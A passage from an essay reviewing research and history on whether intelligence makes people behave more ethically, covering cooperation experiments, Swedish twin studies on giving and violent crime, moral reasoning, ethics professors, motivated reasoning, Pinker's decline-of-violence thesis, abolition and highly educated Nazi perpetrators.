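If intelligence made people more cooperative in general, high scorers should still cooperate more when there is less to gain from it. One version of the Warwick experiment tested this with a continuation probability of 0.5. Cooperation was low in both kinds of group, except in one of the four high-scoring sessions, where it rose over time. In the other three, it declined or stayed roughly level. Proto and colleagues treated the exception as an anomaly, but they decided this after seeing the results, so the experiment can't rule out a smaller advantage for high scorers at 0.5.

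The strategies in the table make sense given the payoffs. At 0.5, the calculation used for the thresholds in this dilemma shows that conditional cooperation is worthwhile only if at least 38% of the other players also use it. Among the high scorers the share was 40%, so conditional cooperation and defection earned almost the same. Among the low scorers it was 23%, so defection was the better choice, and most of them defected.

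In a prisoner's dilemma played only once, defecting earns a player more than cooperating, whatever the other player does. In *Intelligent People Defect More in a One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, Kanazawa and Fontaine tested 68 people, mostly students at the London School of Economics. Each played once against someone they never met and then took an intelligence test. Of those who scored above the median, 37% cooperated, compared with 53% of the rest.

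Kanazawa and Fontaine explain this by evolution. Our ancestors rarely dealt with anyone anonymously, so people find it hard to grasp that nobody will ever know what they did, and more intelligent people find it easier. Some participants played in front of a video of a man who seemed to be playing the same game and sometimes looked into the camera. He couldn't see them, but 56% of them cooperated, compared with 35% of those who faced a blank screen. This effect appeared much stronger among the lower scorers, but the sample was too small to be sure.

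The sample also weakens the main result. The higher-scoring group had only 30 people, and the gap would have vanished if five of them had chosen differently. An analysis using each person's exact score did find a statistically significant link between intelligence and defection, but when Kanazawa and Fontaine analysed the two halves separately, the link appeared only in the lower half. Nearly all the participants were also well above average in intelligence, so the experiment is weak evidence about people in general.

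### Does thinking make people selfish?

The psychologist David Rand's social heuristics hypothesis is a related explanation for why people cooperate when it doesn't benefit them. In everyday life we usually meet the same people again, so we get into the habit of cooperating. When we face an unusual situation with no future consequences, our first impulse is to follow the habit. If we stop to think, we may notice that we could do better by defecting.

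In *Cooperation, Fast and Slow* (2016), Rand pooled the results of 67 studies with 17,647 participants. The experimenters had encouraged some people to rely on intuition and others to deliberate, for instance by varying how much time they had to decide. People cooperated 17.3% more under intuition when cooperation couldn't benefit them, but intuition made no significant difference when it could. Rand's theory predicts this pattern, which suggests that careful thought makes people less generous to those who can't repay them.

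Later work has failed to confirm the finding. Bouwmeester and colleagues (2017) repeated a well-known experiment on time pressure in many laboratories and found no effect on cooperation. Researchers then pooled 82 experiments with 29,315 participants and found that intuition raised cooperation by only about 2 percentage points. Without the six experiments that had told participants to rely on emotion over reason, the effect fell to about 1 point, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

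Part of the dispute is over whether to count the many participants who don't decide within the time limit. Rand's main estimate excluded them, which can distort the result because people who answer in time may differ from those who don't. The larger analysis included everyone. Rand has replied that poor experimental designs may hide the effect, but studies in which more people followed the instructions didn't find noticeably larger effects.

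Even if Rand were right, spending longer on a decision isn't the same as being more intelligent. At Warwick, high scorers took less time to cooperate than to defect. By then they had learned that cooperation benefited them, so it was the obvious choice and defecting took more thought. A quick decision to cooperate may therefore come from a well-learned strategy rather than a generous impulse.

### Generosity

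The best evidence that intelligence does more than help people earn money comes from the experiment by Burks and colleagues with trainee truck drivers. Besides Hit 15, the trainees played a game in which one person could send money to another, who then decided how much to send back. If both cared only about money, the second person would keep everything, so the first would send nothing. Yet trainees with higher test scores sent more when they moved first. When they moved second, they sent back more to partners who had been generous and less to those who hadn't.

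Sending money first can be a profitable gamble if people tend to reciprocate. Kanazawa and Fontaine point out that the link between intelligence and sending money first was no longer statistically significant once Burks and colleagues accounted for people's attitudes to risk. But rewarding a generous partner at the end of the game is harder to explain as self-interest. The more intelligent trainees may have cared more about fairness, or may have been following a habit that serves them well in repeated dealings.

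Other evidence on generosity is mixed. In an experiment by Millet and Dewitte (2007), people could contribute to a fund that would benefit their whole group. Those who gave more than their share were more intelligent on average than those who gave their share or less. But the participants had already seen the group narrowly miss its target twice, so some may have given extra to make sure it succeeded.

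Han and colleagues (2012) had Chinese schoolchildren play simpler games. In the dictator game, one player decides how much money to give away and the other has no say. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide the money, and both get nothing if the other refuses. More intelligent children were no more generous than their classmates in either game. But they did treat others better in a version of the ultimatum game in which players swapped roles, so a child who made a mean offer might soon receive one. This fits the Warwick results, where high scorers were better at finding the profitable strategy and sticking to it, but no more likely to say they had cooperated because it was right.

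## Intelligence, moral reasoning and everyday conduct

Sweden used to give almost every young man an intelligence test as part of compulsory military service. *An inquiry into the relationship between intelligence and prosocial behavior* (Elinder and Erixson, 2025) uses the results to study whether more intelligent people do more for others outside the laboratory. It matches the scores of 1.2 million people, nearly all of them men born between 1951 and 1979, with official records of what they did in middle age.

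The records showed who had given at least 200 kronor (about $20) to a major charity between 2012 and 2015, who had voted in the 2009 European Parliament election, and who lived in a household with an eco-friendly car, meaning one that could run on ethanol, natural gas, biodiesel or electricity.

Giving to charity, voting and having an eco-friendly car were all more common at each higher test score. Men with the highest of the nine possible scores were over five times as likely to give to charity as men with the lowest. Uppsala University's *Intelligence Linked to Behaviors That Benefit Society* reports that, on average, men who scored one standard deviation higher (about 15 IQ points) were 40% more likely to give to charity, 31% more likely to vote and 14% more likely to have an eco-friendly car. These are relative increases. About 17% of the men gave to charity, so a 40% increase would raise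 that to about 24%.

### Comparing twins

The link between intelligence and giving could come from family background, such as educated parents who taught their sons to give, so Elinder and Erixson compared twin brothers. Twins have the same parents and usually the same school and neighbourhood. If the twin with the higher score still gives more often, their shared upbringing can't be the reason.

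The method looks only at differences within each pair:

difference in behaviour = *β* × difference in ability + *γ* × difference in personality + everything else that differs

Here *β* is the remaining link with ability, and anything the brothers share cancels out. "Personality" is a psychological rating from the same military assessment, covering traits such as emotional stability and persistence. The method relies on brothers whose scores differ, and about 70% of the pairs differed by at least one step on the nine-step scale.

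The working paper by Elinder and Erixson gives these results for 5,890 pairs:

| Increase for one standard deviation more ability | All men | Within twin pairs |
|---|---|---|
| **Giving to charity** | 41% | 26% |
| **Voting** | 30% | 11% |
| **Having an eco-friendly car** | 14% | 13% |

So family background explained more than a third of the link with charity and well over half of the link with voting. The result for cars is less certain. It was barely statistically significant in the working paper and, according to *Intelligence found to predict prosocial behaviors like voting and charitable giving* (Petrova, 2026), not significant in the published version, which used 5,786 pairs.

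Twins can still differ in ways that affect both intelligence and generosity. The researchers counted brothers as twins if they had the same parents and were born in the same quarter of a year, so the sample mixes identical twins with fraternal ones, who differ genetically. One brother may also have been seriously ill as a child, or may have more empathy or self-control. The military rating made no difference to any of the three behaviours once the researchers accounted for ability and family, but it measured fitness for service and wasn't designed to detect empathy.

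Intelligence may also work through schooling. The working paper found that education, income and family life explained very little of the link. According to Uppsala University, however, the published study found that education plays an important role but higher income doesn't explain why intelligent people do more. Schools may teach people to care about strangers, but they don't always succeed. *Altruism, bequests and charitable giving* (Elinder, 2019) describes a separate study of a Swedish reform that lengthened primary schooling and put more emphasis on raising generous, tolerant citizens. Pupils under the new system were no more generous or tolerant than those under the old one.

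### Do these acts measure ethics?

Elinder and Erixson claim only that the three behaviours have a prosocial element. People can vote for cruel policies as well as kind ones. The records don't show how anyone voted, and they omit small or anonymous gifts and time spent looking after a sick neighbour. If less intelligent people are more likely to help in these ways, the study will understate their generosity.

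All three behaviours also take some organisation. A related study of Covid-19 vaccination, which Elinder describes in the same report, suggests this can matter a lot. More intelligent Swedes got vaccinated sooner, and this was also true when twins were compared with each other. But the gap almost disappeared where the authorities sent people an appointment instead of leaving them to book one. If less intelligent people had been less concerned about infecting others, a booked appointment shouldn't have made so much difference. They may have been just as willing, but found it harder to weigh up the decision or make the arrangements.

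Measuring a different behaviour can even reverse the result. Mollerstrom and Seim (2014), in *Cognitive Ability and the Demand for Redistribution*, asked people how much income they would redistribute, on a scale from 0 to 100%. People with cognitive ability one standard deviation higher chose, on average, 5 percentage points less redistribution, partly because they earned more and partly because they were more likely to think that success comes from effort. Socialists and libertarians would disagree about whether choosing less redistribution is more ethical.

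A survey of 581 of the Swedish men provides some direct evidence about motives. Men who scored one standard deviation higher in ability rated themselves, on average, 0.15 of a standard deviation more altruistic. The difference is small, and people may flatter themselves, but it counts against the idea that intelligent people are only better organised. Together, the Swedish results support a moderate tendency for more intelligent people to do more of what their society considers public-spirited. However, the results come from a rich and peaceful democracy, where those acts require little sacrifice from most people.

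### Crime

Refraining from harm is a more basic test of conduct than giving to charity. Frisell, Pawitan and Långström (2012), in *Is the Association between General Cognitive Ability and Violent Crime*, followed 700,514 men born in Sweden between 1961 and 1975, using test scores from a military assessment. Among the full brothers in the study, those convicted of violent crime averaged 3.9 out of 9, compared with 5.2 for the others.

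They too compared brothers. Across unrelated men, the coefficient linking ability to convictions for violent crime was −0.19, and accounting for family income and similar factors barely changed it. Between full brothers, it shrank to −0.10. If a man with an average score has a 5% chance of such a conviction, the first coefficient implies a chance of about 10% for a man who scored one standard deviation lower, and the second implies about 7%.

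The coefficient fell less when half-brothers were compared, to −0.13 if they had grown up together and −0.16 if they had grown up apart. This suggests that something in the home explains part of the link, perhaps how the parents treated their children. Some of the fall also comes from errors in the test, which weaken the measured link more when the brothers being compared have similar scores. But Frisell and colleagues calculated that the test would have to be implausibly inaccurate for errors alone to explain the whole fall.

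They also explain a weakness of all such comparisons, including those with twins. Brothers usually have similar scores, so pairs that differ a lot are unusual. One brother may, for example, have had a head injury that lowered his score and also made him more aggressive. Comparing brothers removes the influence of anything they share, but it can exaggerate the influence of differences like this injury. It also can't separate the effect of intelligence from that of traits such as impulsiveness, which brothers share about as much as they share intelligence.

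Frisell and colleagues also think part of the link probably arises because less intelligent offenders are easier to catch and convict. The study covered only violent crime. A man who is able to embezzle money has less reason to rob a shop, so a lower rate of robbery among intelligent men is weak evidence about their honesty.

### Psychopathy

Researchers have tested many people for both intelligence and psychopathy, and the results suggest no strong link in either direction. They don't fit well with the idea that intelligence tends to produce a conscience, which would make psychopaths rare among intelligent people, or with the brilliant, heartless villains often seen in films.

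Michels (2022), in *General Intelligence and the Dark Triad*, combined 152 results from 34,253 people and found a correlation of −0.075 between intelligence and psychopathy. Differences in intelligence therefore account for only about half a percent of the variation in psychopathy. Narcissism and Machiavellianism (a cold, manipulative attitude to other people) had no significant correlation with intelligence, though Michels found far fewer studies of them.

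The average for psychopathy combines several traits. In Michels's analysis, intelligence had a small negative link with the impulsive and criminal side of psychopathy, but none with superficial charm and manipulation. Sánchez de Ribera and colleagues (2019), in *Untangling Intelligence, Psychopathy, Antisocial Personality Disorder, and Conduct Problems*, found a similar overall correlation (−0.07), with a positive link to the manipulative side and a negative one to the emotional side, which includes a lack of guilt and empathy. The correlation with antisocial personality disorder, a diagnosis based more on behaviour, was −0.13.

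As a check, Michels also pooled the original data from seven studies, with 966 people in all, and got a different result, a correlation of −0.32. Each study may have covered too narrow a range of people to show the full relationship, or these seven may have been unusual. Michels trusts the larger analysis more, which is reasonable, but its individual studies could also have covered too narrow a range.

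Even with a correlation of −0.32, there would be many highly intelligent psychopaths. The results fit better with the view that intelligence helps people control their impulses than with the view that it makes them care about others.

### Does better moral reasoning change conduct?

If intelligence improves conduct mainly through moral reasoning, people who reason better about ethics should also behave better. Psychologists often measure this reasoning with the Defining Issues Test, which James Rest developed in the 1970s. He based it on Lawrence Kohlberg's theory that moral thinking develops from fear of punishment to concern for rules and other people's approval, and then to general principles such as justice.

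In the test's best-known story, a man called Heinz has to decide whether to steal a drug that could save his dying wife. Participants read 12 considerations that might affect his choice and rank the four most important, which get 4, 3, 2 and 1 points. The original test has six stories, for a total of 60 points. The score is the percentage of points given to considerations based on principles, so 24 points would give a score of 40%. The participant's view on whether Heinz should steal the drug doesn't affect the score.

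Intelligent people do better on the Defining Issues Test, which measures moral reasoning. Sanders, Lubinski and Benbow (1995) found that gifted adolescents scored higher than others their age, and attributed the difference to their verbal ability (*Does the Defining Issues Test Measure Psychological Phenomena Distinct From Verbal Ability?*). Thoma and colleagues (1999) replied that the test also measures something beyond verbal ability (*Does Moral Judgment Development Reduce to Political Attitudes or Verbal Ability?*).

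People can also recognise a principled answer without giving it themselves. In *The Relationship Between Moral Reasoning and Political Orientation* (1983), Emler, Renwick and Malone had students take the test twice, once as themselves and once as they thought a left-wing radical would. Right-wing and moderate students scored higher when they answered as radicals. They evidently understood the considerations that earn a high score, but didn't think those were the most important. This is evidence against treating the score as a measure of how well people can reason, and stronger evidence against treating it as a measure of what they value.

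Moral reasoning has some connection with behaviour. Blasi (1980), in *Bridging Moral Cognition and Moral Action*, reviewed 75 studies that used various measures. In 57 of them, people with more developed moral reasoning behaved better. Stams and colleagues (2006), in *The Moral Judgment of Juvenile Delinquents*, combined 50 studies and found that young offenders scored 0.76 of a standard deviation lower on moral judgment than other young people. The gap remained after they accounted for intelligence.

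That is a large difference, but if scores in both groups follow a bell curve, about 22% of offenders reason better than the average non-offender. Offending could also lead to weaker moral reasoning, rather than result from it. A teenager who steals regularly has a reason to favour moral arguments that excuse him, and prison gives people little chance to practise thinking about justice.

### Ethics professors

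Few people have practised moral reasoning more than professors of ethics. Schwitzgebel and Rust (2014), in *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors*, surveyed 198 of them in the United States, along with 208 other philosophers and 167 professors in other departments. They asked about everyday matters such as voting, giving to charity, donating blood and keeping in touch with one's mother. They could check the answers to some questions against actual behaviour. They also sent the professors emails that seemed to come from students and counted the replies.

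Ethicists didn't behave clearly better than both other groups on any of the issues. All three groups answered about 60% of the emails.

The gap between opinion and conduct was clearest over meat. Sixty percent of the ethicists said it was morally bad to regularly eat the meat of mammals, compared with 45% of the other philosophers and 19% of the professors outside philosophy. But 37% of the ethicists had eaten such meat at their last evening meal, compared with 33% of the other philosophers and 45% of the professors outside philosophy.

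These figures don't show how many ethicists were hypocrites, because those who ate meat may mostly have seen nothing wrong with it. Views on voting predicted behaviour better among ethicists than among other professors, but views on charity predicted it worse.

Most of the answers were self-reported, and ethicists may be more honest about their failings. The emails avoid this problem, as does an earlier study by Schwitzgebel, *Do Ethicists Steal More Books?* (2009). He found that obscure ethics books, the kind mostly specialists borrow, were about 50% more likely to be missing from university libraries than similar books on other philosophical subjects. But he couldn't tell who had taken them.

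Another objection is that people may go into ethics because they find it hard to behave well, and would behave worse without it. The study can't rule this out, because the professors chose their own subjects. All three groups were highly educated, so the study doesn't show how professors compare with people who have never thought much about ethics. And much of academic ethics is about the meaning of moral words or rare dilemmas, which may have little to do with everyday conduct such as answering emails.

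In *The moral behavior of ethics professors: A replication-extension in German-speaking countries*, Schönegger and Wagner (2019) repeated the study with 417 professors and again found that ethicists behaved no better on most issues. Vegetarianism was an exception, where ethicists had both stricter views and stricter habits.

An experiment with students gives stronger evidence that moral argument can change behaviour. For *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?* (2020), Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer assigned 1,332 students to discuss the ethics of eating meat or of giving to charity. They checked campus restaurant receipts for 495 of the students. The share of purchases containing meat fell from 52% to 45% among students who had discussed eating meat, and stayed at 52% among those who had discussed charity.

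The students who changed their habits could do so easily, since the same restaurants sold other food. Many had probably never thought hard about the question, whereas the professors had had years to act on any arguments they found convincing. The students may have been moved by their classmates or by vivid facts about farms as much as by the reasoning. Still, the experiment makes it hard to argue that moral reasoning never affects conduct.

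### Does skill remove bias?

Reasoning can improve people's conduct only if they follow it to conclusions they dislike. Psychologists call it "motivated reasoning" when people instead reason to defend a conclusion they already want.

Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017) tested whether mathematical skill protects people from this, in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*. They gave about 1,100 Americans a test of numeracy, the ability to work with numbers, and then some made-up results to interpret. One version was about a cream for treating a rash:

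| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| **Used the cream** | 223 | 75 |
| **Did not use it** | 107 | 21 |

The cream seems to do harm, since only 75% of those who used it got better, compared with 84% of those who didn't. At first glance it seems to work, because 223 is the largest number, and most participants got the answer wrong. More numerate people did better, whatever their politics.

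Other participants saw the same numbers in a table showing whether crime had risen or fallen in cities with and without a ban on carrying concealed handguns. The researchers swapped the column headings for some participants, so that the correct answer favoured the ban in only one version. These participants did better when the correct answer suited their politics, by about 25 percentage points among the less numerate and about 45 among the highly numerate.

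Kahan and colleagues concluded that numerate people use their skill selectively. If the large number in the corner suggests that the gun ban works, someone who supports the ban may stop there. If it suggests that the ban fails, she has a reason to keep looking, and if she's good with numbers she will discover that the percentages point the other way. A less numerate supporter also wants to find a mistake, but may not know how.

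The finding that skill makes the bias worse has not held up well. Ballarini and Sloman (2017), in *Reasons and the "Motivated Numeracy Effect"*, found motivated reasoning in general but no sign that it was stronger among numerate people. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) reported a similar result in *No Association Between Numerical Ability and Politically Motivated Reasoning in a Large US Probability Sample*. Skill may not increase the bias, but these studies don't show that it removes it.

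The psychologists Keith Stanovich and Richard West study why intelligent people make mistakes in reasoning. For *Natural Myside Bias Is Independent of Cognitive Ability* (2007), they asked over 1,400 students to judge factual claims about subjects such as smoking, drinking and religion. Smokers, for instance, were less willing than others to accept a claim about the harm smoking does. More intelligent students favoured their own side about as much as the rest.

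Stanovich and West also asked Americans about a car that was unusually likely to kill people in other vehicles. 78% wanted to ban a German car from American roads, but only 51% thought that Germany should ban an American one. Intelligence again made little difference to this bias. To avoid it, participants only had to apply the same rule to both countries, and nearly all of them could have done so if they had thought to.

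### How reasoning corrects and defends

Some of what looks like bias may be sensible. If 20 good studies have found that a drug works and a new one finds that it doesn't, it is reasonable to check the new study more carefully. Two people who start with different evidence can therefore examine the same result differently without either reasoning badly. Somebody does reason badly if she keeps checking every unwelcome result until she finds a flaw, but accepts welcome results with the same flaw.

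People correct a mistake the same way they defend one, by looking for a reason to doubt a claim, and more intelligent people usually find better reasons. The outcome depends on which claims they decide to doubt. They are more likely to doubt their own if being wrong would hurt them or if they have to consider the alternative. In Ballarini and Sloman's experiment, when people had to look at both interpretations of the numbers before choosing, the more numerate were *more* likely to accept the correct one even if it went against their politics.

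In *Why Do Humans Reason?* (2011), Mercier and Sperber argue that reasoning evolved mainly to persuade others and to judge their arguments. They say this makes us good at finding faults in other people's claims but lazy about checking our own. If they are right, people who disagree can reason much better together than alone.

*Collaborative Reasoning* (Moshman and Geil, 1998) describes an experiment in which students solved a logic puzzle by choosing which cards to turn over to test a rule. Only 9% of students who worked alone got it right, compared with 75% of groups. But those students had no stake in the answer. If everyone in a group wants the same conclusion, its most intelligent members may simply give the rest better arguments for it.

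## Educated societies and educated perpetrators

If intelligent people mostly find better arguments for their own side, a society could become more intelligent without becoming kinder. However, the psychologist Steven Pinker argues in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) that violence has fallen over the centuries and that better reasoning is one of the main causes.

Pinker's clearest evidence is the fall in homicide. Europe had about 40 murders a year for every 100,000 people in the fourteenth century, and 1.3 by the end of the twentieth. He also estimates that about 15% of people in societies without a state died violently, five times the share who died in the twentieth century from war, genocide and man-made famine combined. Most countries have also given up slavery, witch trials and punishment by torture, which earlier generations took for granted.

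People also got better at intelligence tests during the twentieth century. The philosopher James Flynn discovered this when he noticed that test companies kept having to reset the average. A typical person from 1910 would score about 70 by today's standards. The gains were mainly in abstract reasoning, such as seeing what a pound and an inch have in common, and Pinker doesn't conclude that general intelligence has risen. He attributes the gains to longer schooling and the spread of scientific thinking into everyday life.

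Reason might reduce violence by discrediting the beliefs that excuse it, such as the belief that Jews poison wells. Like Singer, Pinker thinks that anyone who argues "you shouldn't hurt me" has to accept the same argument from other people. He says this holds on two conditions, that the reasoners care about their own well-being and that they live among other reasoners who can affect it. The second condition was often not met, because many of history's victims could do very little to the people who attacked them.

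Pinker gives less credit to moral conviction. He suspects that religious wars, revolutions and executions for victimless crimes have killed more people than conquerors with no moral purpose.

The timing of changes in homicide doesn't fit the rise in intelligence test scores very well. Most of the fall in European homicide came before 1900, when nobody was taking such tests. From the 1960s to the early 1990s, homicide rose in the United States and much of Western Europe while scores kept rising too. The spread of literacy fits the earlier decline better, but so does the growth of states with courts and police. Pinker accepts that reason wasn't the only cause. In a talk reported by the World Bank, he attributed the peace between the great powers to institutions and norms, including trade and democracy.

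Pinker says only that a "moral Flynn effect" is not a crazy idea. The *Reason* magazine article *Are We Becoming Morally Smarter?* goes further, arguing that people who have learned to group dogs and rabbits together as mammals also find it easier to see members of other races as people like themselves. But classifying can also divide people, as when the race scientists of the nineteenth and twentieth centuries devoted themselves to sorting humans by race.

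Pinker's own examples of past moral failure are Theodore Roosevelt and the young Winston Churchill, who both wrote about other races with open contempt. According to Big Think, he calls this "moral stupidity". Yet neither man was bad at abstract reasoning, and Churchill later won the Nobel Prize in Literature. A six-year-old today who knows not to judge people by their skin colour has had better teachers, who grew up after other people had fought and won the argument, and she doesn't need to reason better than Churchill to know it.

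### Are wars becoming rarer?

Trends in war deaths are harder to judge than trends in murders because a few enormous wars cause most of the deaths. The computer scientist Aaron Clauset studied 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003 in *Trends and Fluctuations in the Severity of Interstate Wars* (2018). He estimates that wars at least ten times as deadly are about 30% as common. Each tenfold step up in size therefore adds roughly three times as many deaths as the step below it, and a long run of small wars is weak evidence about the long-term average.

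A long gap between huge wars isn't very surprising either. Suppose a war as deadly as the Second World War breaks out at random, on average once every *m* years. The chance of getting through *t* years without one is

e<sup>−*t*/*m*</sup>.

If *m* is 100, the chance of 80 peaceful years is about 45%. Even if *m* is 50, the chance is about 20%. Clauset calculated that the relative peace since 1945 would have to last another 100 to 140 years before statisticians could confidently call it a trend.

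Pinker could still be right, since a real change in 1945 could be too recent to detect. But nuclear weapons would explain such a change at least as well as better reasoning would. Pinker also noted in 2011 that the first decade of this century had seen fewer war deaths than any of the previous five decades. Wars in Syria, Ethiopia and Ukraine followed, and the Uppsala Conflict Data Program counted more deaths from organised violence in 2022 than in any year since the Rwandan genocide of 1994.

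His case is much stronger for murder, torture and slavery, where the totals don't depend on a handful of events.

### What ended slavery

Thomas Clarkson is one of the clearest cases of somebody reasoning his way to a moral conclusion and then acting on it. In 1785, he entered a Latin essay competition at Cambridge University on whether it was lawful to enslave people against their will. He entered for the prize and won it, but what he had read about the slave trade disturbed him so much that he gave up a career in the Church and spent most of his life campaigning against the trade.

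Thomas Jefferson had reached the same conclusion and had as much moral understanding as Clarkson, but unlike Clarkson, he owned a plantation. He condemned the slave trade in his draft of the Declaration of Independence, yet he enslaved more than 600 people over his lifetime and freed only a handful.

Aaronson credits education with bringing about the abolition of slavery by widening people's empathy. Pinker, in *Enlightenment Wars*, similarly argues that slavery, imperialism and genocide are as old as civilisation, and that people first singled them out as evils during the Enlightenment. Ideas clearly mattered, but many who acted on them had religious motives. Nine of the twelve founders of the London abolition committee in 1787 were Quakers. Jervis (2011), in *Pinker the Prophet*, complains more generally that Pinker associates religion with intolerance and gives it too little credit for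 movements against war and for human rights.

The campaigners also needed many supporters and political skill. In 1792 about 390,000 people signed petitions against the slave trade, but the House of Lords blocked abolition. In 1806 a lawyer named James Stephen helped design a bill that stopped British traders from supplying slaves to foreign colonies. Its backers presented it as a way to hurt France, with whom Britain was at war. The new law ended much of the trade before the slave owners' allies had organised against it, and Parliament banned the rest the following year.

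Historians have argued for decades about how far economic interests explain Britain's turn against slavery. Eric Williams claimed in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) that Britain turned against slavery once it had stopped being useful to the economy. Seymour Drescher replied in *Econocide* (1977) that the plantations were still profitable when Britain abolished the slave trade. If Drescher is right, as many historians now think, abolishing the trade was a moral achievement and not just an economic decision. But economic interests still affected the terms. When Parliament abolished slavery itself in 1833, it paid the owners £20 million, around 40% of the government's yearly spending, and paid the slaves nothing.

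Enslaved people also made slavery harder to maintain. Those in the French colony of Saint-Domingue rebelled in 1791, and France abolished slavery three years later. Napoleon tried to restore it and lost the colony. A large revolt in Jamaica in 1831 helped convince the British Parliament that slavery couldn't continue. So some victims did affect the well-being of the people who were reasoning about them.

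Voting rights were only loosely related to education. Switzerland had excellent schools and universities, but its women couldn't vote in national elections until 1971, almost 80 years after women in New Zealand. Changing the Swiss constitution required a referendum in which only men could vote, and they rejected women's suffrage in 1959.

### Conquest by advanced states

While Europeans were getting better educated and abolishing slavery, they were conquering most of the world. Europeans controlled or had colonised 35% of the Earth's land in 1800 and 84% in 1914, according to the historian Daniel Headrick in *The Tools of Empire* (1981). Knowledge made this possible. Quinine kept European soldiers alive in places where malaria had killed them, steamships carried them up rivers, and machine guns let them defeat much larger armies. At Omdurman in Sudan in 1898, a British-led force killed more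 than 10,000 people and lost 48.

Germany probably had the best universities in the world when its army drove the Herero people of South West Africa into the desert in 1904 and cut them off from water. The army and the camps that followed killed most of the Herero. German scientists then collected the skulls of the dead for research on race.

Reasoning helped end one of the worst colonial regimes. Around 1900, a shipping clerk called E. D. Morel noticed that ships from the Congo Free State, the private colony of King Leopold II of Belgium, arrived full of rubber and ivory but went back carrying mainly guns and ammunition. Since almost nothing was going out to pay for the rubber, he correctly concluded that the Congolese were being forced to work. But he then had to build an international movement, and Leopold gave up the colony only in 1908, under pressure from the British and American governments.

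Industrial killing needed even more expertise. In 1939 German doctors began a programme to kill disabled patients, and they had gassed about 70,000 by August 1941. Hitler suspended the gassings that month, three weeks after the Catholic bishop of Münster condemned the killings in a sermon. Doctors still went on killing patients by starvation and injection. In 1942 Fritz Sander, an engineer at the company that built the ovens at Auschwitz, applied for a patent on a crematorium that could burn bodies continuously.

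Professors produced much of Nazi racial theory and taught it in respectable universities, so education spread it along with everything else. Pinker could fairly say that good reasoning destroys this kind of nonsense, but the people best placed to refute it often had careers that depended on it.

### Did the best scientists reject Hitler?

Aaronson admits that some Nazis had doctorates and professorships, but says most of them were mediocrities who resented better scholars such as Max Planck. He names the physicists Werner Heisenberg and Pascual Jordan as two of the few exceptions.

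Even outstanding scientists did not all oppose the Nazis. When Hitler took power in January 1933, four German winners of the Nobel Prize in Physics were living in Germany and had no Jewish ancestry to make them targets: Max Planck, Max von Laue, Philipp Lenard and Johannes Stark. Laue opposed the Nazis throughout. Planck disliked them, but he stayed in his post and tried to work with them. Lenard and Stark had publicly supported Hitler since 1924. Resentment explains a lot about those two, who hated both Einstein and his physics, but they had won their prizes for first-rate work. The biochemist Adolf Butenandt joined the Nazi Party in 1936 and won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry three years later. The zoologist Konrad Lorenz joined in 1938 and won a Nobel Prize in 1973.

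The record looks worse for larger groups, such as doctors and biologists. Michael Kater's *Doctors Under Hitler* (1989) found that about 45% of German physicians joined the Nazi party, and Ute Deichmann's *Biologists Under Hitler* reports that more than half of the biologists she studied joined. About a tenth of all Germans were members, but that figure includes children, and relatively few women joined, so the gap between physicians and other adult men was smaller than it seems. Robert Proctor's *Racial Hygiene* (1988) makes a fairer comparison, with other professions, and concludes that doctors joined earlier and in greater numbers than any of them.

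Many of these people joined to advance their careers. Doctors gained jobs and patients when the regime drove out their Jewish colleagues. This makes them less fanatical than the figures suggest, though hardly more ethical. But careerism can't explain the students, because Nazis took control of Germany's national student federation in 1931, when the party was still in opposition and joining did nothing for a student's prospects in the civil service.

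Aaronson also calls the Second World War a huge test of the orthogonality thesis. He argues that the more moral side won partly because its morality attracted cleverer people. Refugees did contribute a great deal to the atomic bomb project, but most of them had left because the Nazis classed them or their wives as Jewish, so persecution determined which side they joined more than moral judgement did. The Allies also included Stalin's Soviet Union, which did most of the fighting against the German army and had not attracted people by its morality.

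His argument is stronger as a point about institutions. A regime that persecutes people for their ancestry will lose talented people, and it can lose a war as a result. This gives a government a practical reason not to persecute useful people, but no reason to spare anyone else.

### Doctorates at Wannsee

On 20 January 1942, 15 senior officials met in a villa at Wannsee, outside Berlin, to coordinate the murder of Europe's Jews. Eight of them had doctorates, mostly in law. The two men who did most to organise the meeting, Reinhard Heydrich and Adolf Eichmann, had no degrees. Heydrich, who chaired it, was a former naval officer, and Eichmann, who prepared the minutes, had left school without a qualification.

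Heydrich ran the Reich Security Main Office, which combined the Gestapo, the criminal police and the SS intelligence service. Michael Wildt studied 221 of its leaders for *An Uncompromising Generation*. About two-thirds had been to university and about a third had doctorates, at a time when only a few percent of Germans went to university. Many also led killing units in the field. Otto Rasch, who had two doctorates, commanded the unit responsible for shooting more than 33,000 Jews at Babi Yar, near Kyiv, in two days.

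The regime chose these men for jobs that required them to draft regulations, run departments and write reports. A German ministry of agriculture would have been full of law graduates too, so their degrees don't show that education made them worse.

Suppose, using invented figures, that 5% of adults have degrees, and that graduates and non-graduates are equally willing to help run a programme of mass murder. If the regime is 40 times as likely to appoint a willing graduate as a willing non-graduate, its senior staff will include 200 graduates (40 × 5) for every 95 non-graduates. About 68% will have degrees, close to Wildt's figure, even though education has had no effect on anyone's willingness to take part.

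The Nazi regime found willing people at every level of education and gave them different work. Men with little schooling did much of the shooting. The historian Christopher Browning described one such unit, Reserve Police Battalion 101, in *Ordinary Men* (1992). It had about 500 men, mostly middle-aged and working class, from in and around Hamburg. They shot at least 38,000 Jews and forced 45,000 more onto trains to the Treblinka death camp. Before their first massacre, their commander offered to excuse any of the older men who didn't feel up to it. Only about a dozen stepped forward, though others dropped out once the shooting had begun.

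University may still have made some of Wildt's men more dangerous, probably more through the company they kept than through the lectures. Many had been too young to fight in the First World War and became radical through student politics in the 1920s. There they met like-minded people and learned to see ruthlessness as rational and objective.

### The intelligence tests at Nuremberg

The American psychologist Gustave Gilbert gave intelligence tests to 21 of the leading Nazis on trial at Nuremberg in 1945. Their scores ranged from 106 for Julius Streicher, who published an antisemitic newspaper, to 143 for Hjalmar Schacht, a former head of the central bank. Hermann Göring scored 138. The average was 128, higher than the scores of about 97% of people.

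These numbers are less precise than they look. Gilbert had to use an improvised German version of an American test and leave out parts that depended too heavily on language or culture. The test also adjusts scores for age, which helped Schacht, who was 68. The prisoners were bored and competitive, and Göring was very proud when he did well. Hitler, Himmler, Goebbels and Heydrich were all dead, so nobody ever tested them.

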